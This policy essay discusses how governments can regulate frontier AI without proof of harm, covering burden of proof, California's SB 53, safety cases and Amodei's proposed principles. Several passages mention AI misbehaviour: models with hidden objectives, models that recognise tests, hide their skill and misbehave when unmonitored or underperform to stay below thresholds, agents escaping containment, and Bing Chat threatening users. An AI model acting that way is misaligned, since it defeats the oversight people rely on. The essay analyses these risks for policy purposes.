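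Still, regulators who refuse to make a rule unless compliance can be verified may end up demanding proof of harm as well. This is most likely with hidden objectives. Tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, or reliably find one if it does, so a developer can argue that a rule against hidden objectives would be unenforceable and that nobody has shown they are a problem. If regulators accepted both arguments, one of the least understood dangers would have no rule.

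### Lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from collecting the evidence they need. One of its examples is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, saying the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

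Other industries have benefited from similar arguments. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and his co-authors print these statements beside one about AI, with the subjects blanked out, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

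The resemblance shows that the argument is useful to an industry with something to hide, but not that it is always wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be dangerous, so those cases can't show how often a request for more evidence is reasonable. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes such requests as one camp. But they complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had business interests in AI.

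AI also differs from these cases because a developer can't disclose a hidden objective that it doesn't know its model has. Fossil fuel companies, by contrast, had internal reports that predicted severe harm, so a law requiring disclosure might have shortened the delay. AI companies do keep some evidence to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

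### Too early or too late

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations illustrates the danger of acting early, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Casper and colleagues had defended such thresholds for paperwork rules on the grounds that a badly placed one would only make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. They didn't consider that it could also exempt a frontier model from the rules.

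The space shuttle Challenger illustrates the danger of waiting. It had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine flights without a failure are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

AI developers have faced the dilemma too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that before AI's radical effects appeared, the right policies were hard to design even where the political will existed. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore focused on measures that would keep options open or show what was coming, such as transparency laws. He now considers those measures insufficient.

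### Laws that produce evidence

Governments can soften the dilemma by passing laws designed mainly to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these cost less and reduce the ignorance.

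They list 15 objectives for such rules. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government, report serious incidents, document their computing use and shutdown procedures, and let outsiders assess their risks. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. By their count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, and the United States one.

None of the seven jurisdictions examined met the objective of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. Such comparison would discourage the bland records that companies keep when they fear lawsuits. If four developers recorded a test for sabotage and a fifth didn't, the fifth developer's lawyers would have to explain why.

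One objection is that this information could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it did, the evidence would have persuaded people, which is the point of evidence-based policy. That is a good answer for dangers that better records can reveal, but for hidden objectives, the 15 measures would mostly produce records of searches that found nothing.

Governments can also help outsiders look for evidence. Many developers' terms of service forbid the attacks researchers use to measure how easily a criminal could misuse a model. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for good-faith research.

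Legislators can also agree in advance on how they will respond to a particular finding. A legislator who expects dangerous models next year and one who never expects them could both vote for a restriction that takes effect only when a model passes a stated test. Without such a trigger, a law that requires evidence to be collected can become another way to put off a decision.

### California's experiment

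SB 53 is the best example of a law built to generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains its logic. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

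Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but want improvements in three areas. (One of the writers now works at Anthropic and one of the advisers at OpenAI.) California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, since for now it can trust companies more easily than it can check their claims. A newer law lets the government accredit private auditors, but the criteria for choosing them aren't due until May 2027 and no developer has to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

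The state also needs information about serious incidents. Employees could supply some of it, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected. An engineer who isn't sure the law covers her may not report what she knows.

The third concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and each model helps build a stronger one. SB 53 depends on legislators having time to read the evidence and pass another law. New California laws usually take effect the following January, and by then a model described in the evidence could be several generations old.

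In September 2026 Newsom ordered California's agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors inside companies and kill switches, according to Moses. The state's proposals in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Newsom had earlier vetoed a bill containing some of the same measures, partly for lack of evidence. The attack on Hugging Face may have done more to change minds than any report filed under SB 53.

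### Who has to prove what

When evidence can't settle whether a model is safe enough, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $1 billion, and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or 1,000 times as much. If p is the chance that the model would cause this catastrophe, delay pays on average when

p × $1 trillion > $1 billion

and therefore whenever p is above 0.1%.

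The regulator now has to estimate p. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that she starts with a 5% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and that the model passes a test that catches four in five such models. The chance falls to about 1%. p then depends on what share of models with a hidden objective would cause the catastrophe, and nobody has the data to determine that. If one in five would, p is about 0.2% and she should delay the release. If one in twenty would, p is about 0.05% and she should allow it.

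The same evidence about the same model can lead to different outcomes, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the law makes her prove that p is above 0.1%, she fails and the developer releases the model. If the developer must instead prove that p is below 0.1%, it fails and the model stays off the market.

These numbers are a reason to place the burden on the developer. An unnecessary delay costs at most $1 billion, whereas releasing a model for which p is really 5% costs $50 billion on average. But a delay helps only if someone uses the three months to find and fix the danger. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%.

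The size of the harm is also a guess, and a pessimist can always justify delay by guessing higher. If the harm were a million times worse than the delay, the threshold would be one in a million, and no developer could show that its model's risk was below that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations altogether. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. They are right to distrust a figure like 0.2%, but a regulator who allows the release because she can't estimate p is still acting as if p were below the threshold.

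Anthropic's proposals show how much the burden of proof matters. A confidential draft bill from the company would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent. Critics objected to letting a company set an acceptable number of casualties. The imminence requirement may matter more than the number, because a model with a hidden objective might show no sign of danger until it acts on that objective.

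### Four ways to act without proof

A regulator who can't get proof still has several options. The table compares their costs and how each can go wrong.

| Response | What somebody must show | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim to what people can check | That the developer searched for the danger as it said it did | Low: staff time and an audit | The danger falls outside the narrower claim |
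| Regulate actions and access | That the limits are in place and hold | Moderate: slower or less useful products | The model, a thief or a user gets around the limits |
| Require a safety case | That an argument for the model's safety survives criticism | High: months of work for the developer and expert reviewers | The argument rests on a false assumption |
| Restrict until evidence exists | That nobody is building or using the restricted model | Highest: lost benefits, and monitoring of every competitor | The evidence never comes, or others carry on in secret |

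Narrowing the claim is cheap, and is enough when the remaining danger is small. Otherwise the regulator needs to combine it with another response.

Limits on actions and access don't require anyone to know what is inside a model. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, when tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies outside the AI industry can apply limits too. A company that sells DNA can screen its orders without knowing anything about its customers' AI models. But limits on access are much harder to maintain once anyone can download a model. Limits on actions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

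A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants to let a model write code for its own staff. The developer might argue that the model is unlikely to try to sabotage the code, that it probably lacks the skill to do so unnoticed, and that monitors would probably catch it if it tried. The developer supports each claim with test results, and reviewers look for the weakest claim.

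But the three claims can all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests might hide its motives and its skill, and misbehave only when it isn't being monitored. The reviewers may therefore help most by looking for a single mistake that would undermine several parts of the argument.

Other industries have long used safety cases, with mixed results. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its manufacturer had recently drawn up a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

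OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the model, but OpenAI still judges its own argument. Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits would also rely on developers proving their safeguards. As Parekh points out, the proposal gives government no role and includes no enforcement, so it leaves open who could reject a developer's proof.

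Restricting a model until evidence exists protects people best if the restriction holds and the evidence eventually comes. If the evidence never comes, a temporary measure becomes permanent. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Amodei wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A government that imposes a restriction should therefore say what finding would end it. If the concern is hidden objectives, the government might accept a method that finds nearly all the objectives researchers plant in test models, though this wouldn't prove that the restricted model has none.

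### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and when they sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop the next one. An agency would stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

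The last principle moves much of the burden of proof onto developers. The October draft would have required the government to point to an imminent catastrophe, but under the November outline, as Parekh reads it, the agency could act without doing so if a model was too capable for its safeguards. Capability is also easier to demonstrate than the absence of a hidden objective. But a model that underperforms in tests could stay below the threshold, and the agency would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

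The 60-day waiting period would be a short version of restricting a model until evidence exists, and its value depends on what evaluators do with the time. Sixty days is longer than the three weeks in which a METR researcher found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, but much shorter than the years a thorough audit takes. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which leaves time for little more than prepared tests. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

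David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He said, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The arithmetic partly supports him, since a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million but 20% for a start-up with sales of $5 million.

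A law could avoid most of that problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does. Amodei's principles are also meant for frontier models. The exemption creates a different weakness, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks's charge doesn't fit the power to block training runs very well, since that power would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The charge fits the October draft better, because that bill would have made it hard for the government to act against Anthropic's models. Capture could also happen later, if the agency had to rely on the largest developers to design its tests and train its staff.

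Congress hasn't passed any of this. Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both houses from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on developers, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. If Congress overrides the states before it has a working system of its own, it will lose much of the evidence that laws like SB 53 were meant to provide.
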